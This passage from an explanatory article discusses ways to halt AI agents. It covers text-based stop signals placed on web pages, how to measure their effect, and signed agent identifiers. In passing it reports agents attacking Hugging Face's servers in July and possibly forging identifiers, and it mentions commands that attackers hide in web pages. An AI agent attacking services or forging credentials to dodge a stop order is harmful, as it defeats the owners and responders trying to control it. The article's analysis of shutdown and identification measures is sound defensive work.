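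A signal halted some agents on some attempts, and success depended heavily on the model. No signal spared the harmless agents. The measured rates are also upper limits, because Lee and colleagues placed the text where the agent was certain to read it. On a real website, an agent might never open the page containing the text.

Tests of a stop signal have to separate agents that the signal stopped from agents that would have refused anyway. Suppose that 40 of 100 agents refuse a malicious request before they reach the signal, and 30 halt when they read it. The signal's success rate is then 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%. Disruption to harmless agents needs its own measure. If the same signal cuts the success rate on harmless tasks by 15 percentage points and halts 30% of all malicious runs, the ratio of the two is 0.5. With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the signal would spoil one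 harmless task for every two malicious ones it stopped.

Some owners would accept that, for instance if they want no agents on their site at all. But text on a page has a deeper problem as a general off-switch, because attackers also hide commands in web pages. A model that resists those commands as well as Fable 5 did in *ShutdownMod* would probably also ignore a legitimate stop signal from a stranger. A signature would help only if the agent checked it, and an agent with malicious instructions might not.

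### What agent identifiers would add

Police who find a runaway truck can read its plate and call the owner. Hugging Face's staff had no similar identifier in July. With one, responders could answer in seconds most of the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues raise about a stop order, such as whom to contact.

To be useful for stopping, it would have to say more than "this is an AI agent". It should give:

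- a separate number for each instance, so that a stop can be narrow;
- the number of the instance that started it, so that one order can cover all its helpers;
- the organisation running it, with a contact who can stop it at any hour;
- an expiry time and a digital signature, so that nobody can easily forge or reuse it.

IDs for agents could help even though the most dangerous copies would not carry them. A stranger running a stolen model has no reason to register it, and an agent using someone's stolen password looks like that person. Thieves also swap number plates, but plates still help because most vehicles have them and a truck without one attracts attention. Banks, cloud companies and software platforms could similarly refuse sensitive requests from agents that cannot identify themselves. An unregistered copy would then have to pass for a human or find a service that does not require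 an ID.

Identifiers would also reduce honest users' privacy. A supplier could use the numbers to learn how many agents a customer runs and what they are doing, and a permanent public register would make that worse. The identifier could instead show outsiders only a random number and a contact address, while the operator kept the rest of the information. In July, that would have been enough for Hugging Face to contact OpenAI during the attack, if Hugging Face's servers had required an identifier and the agents had not found a way to forge one.
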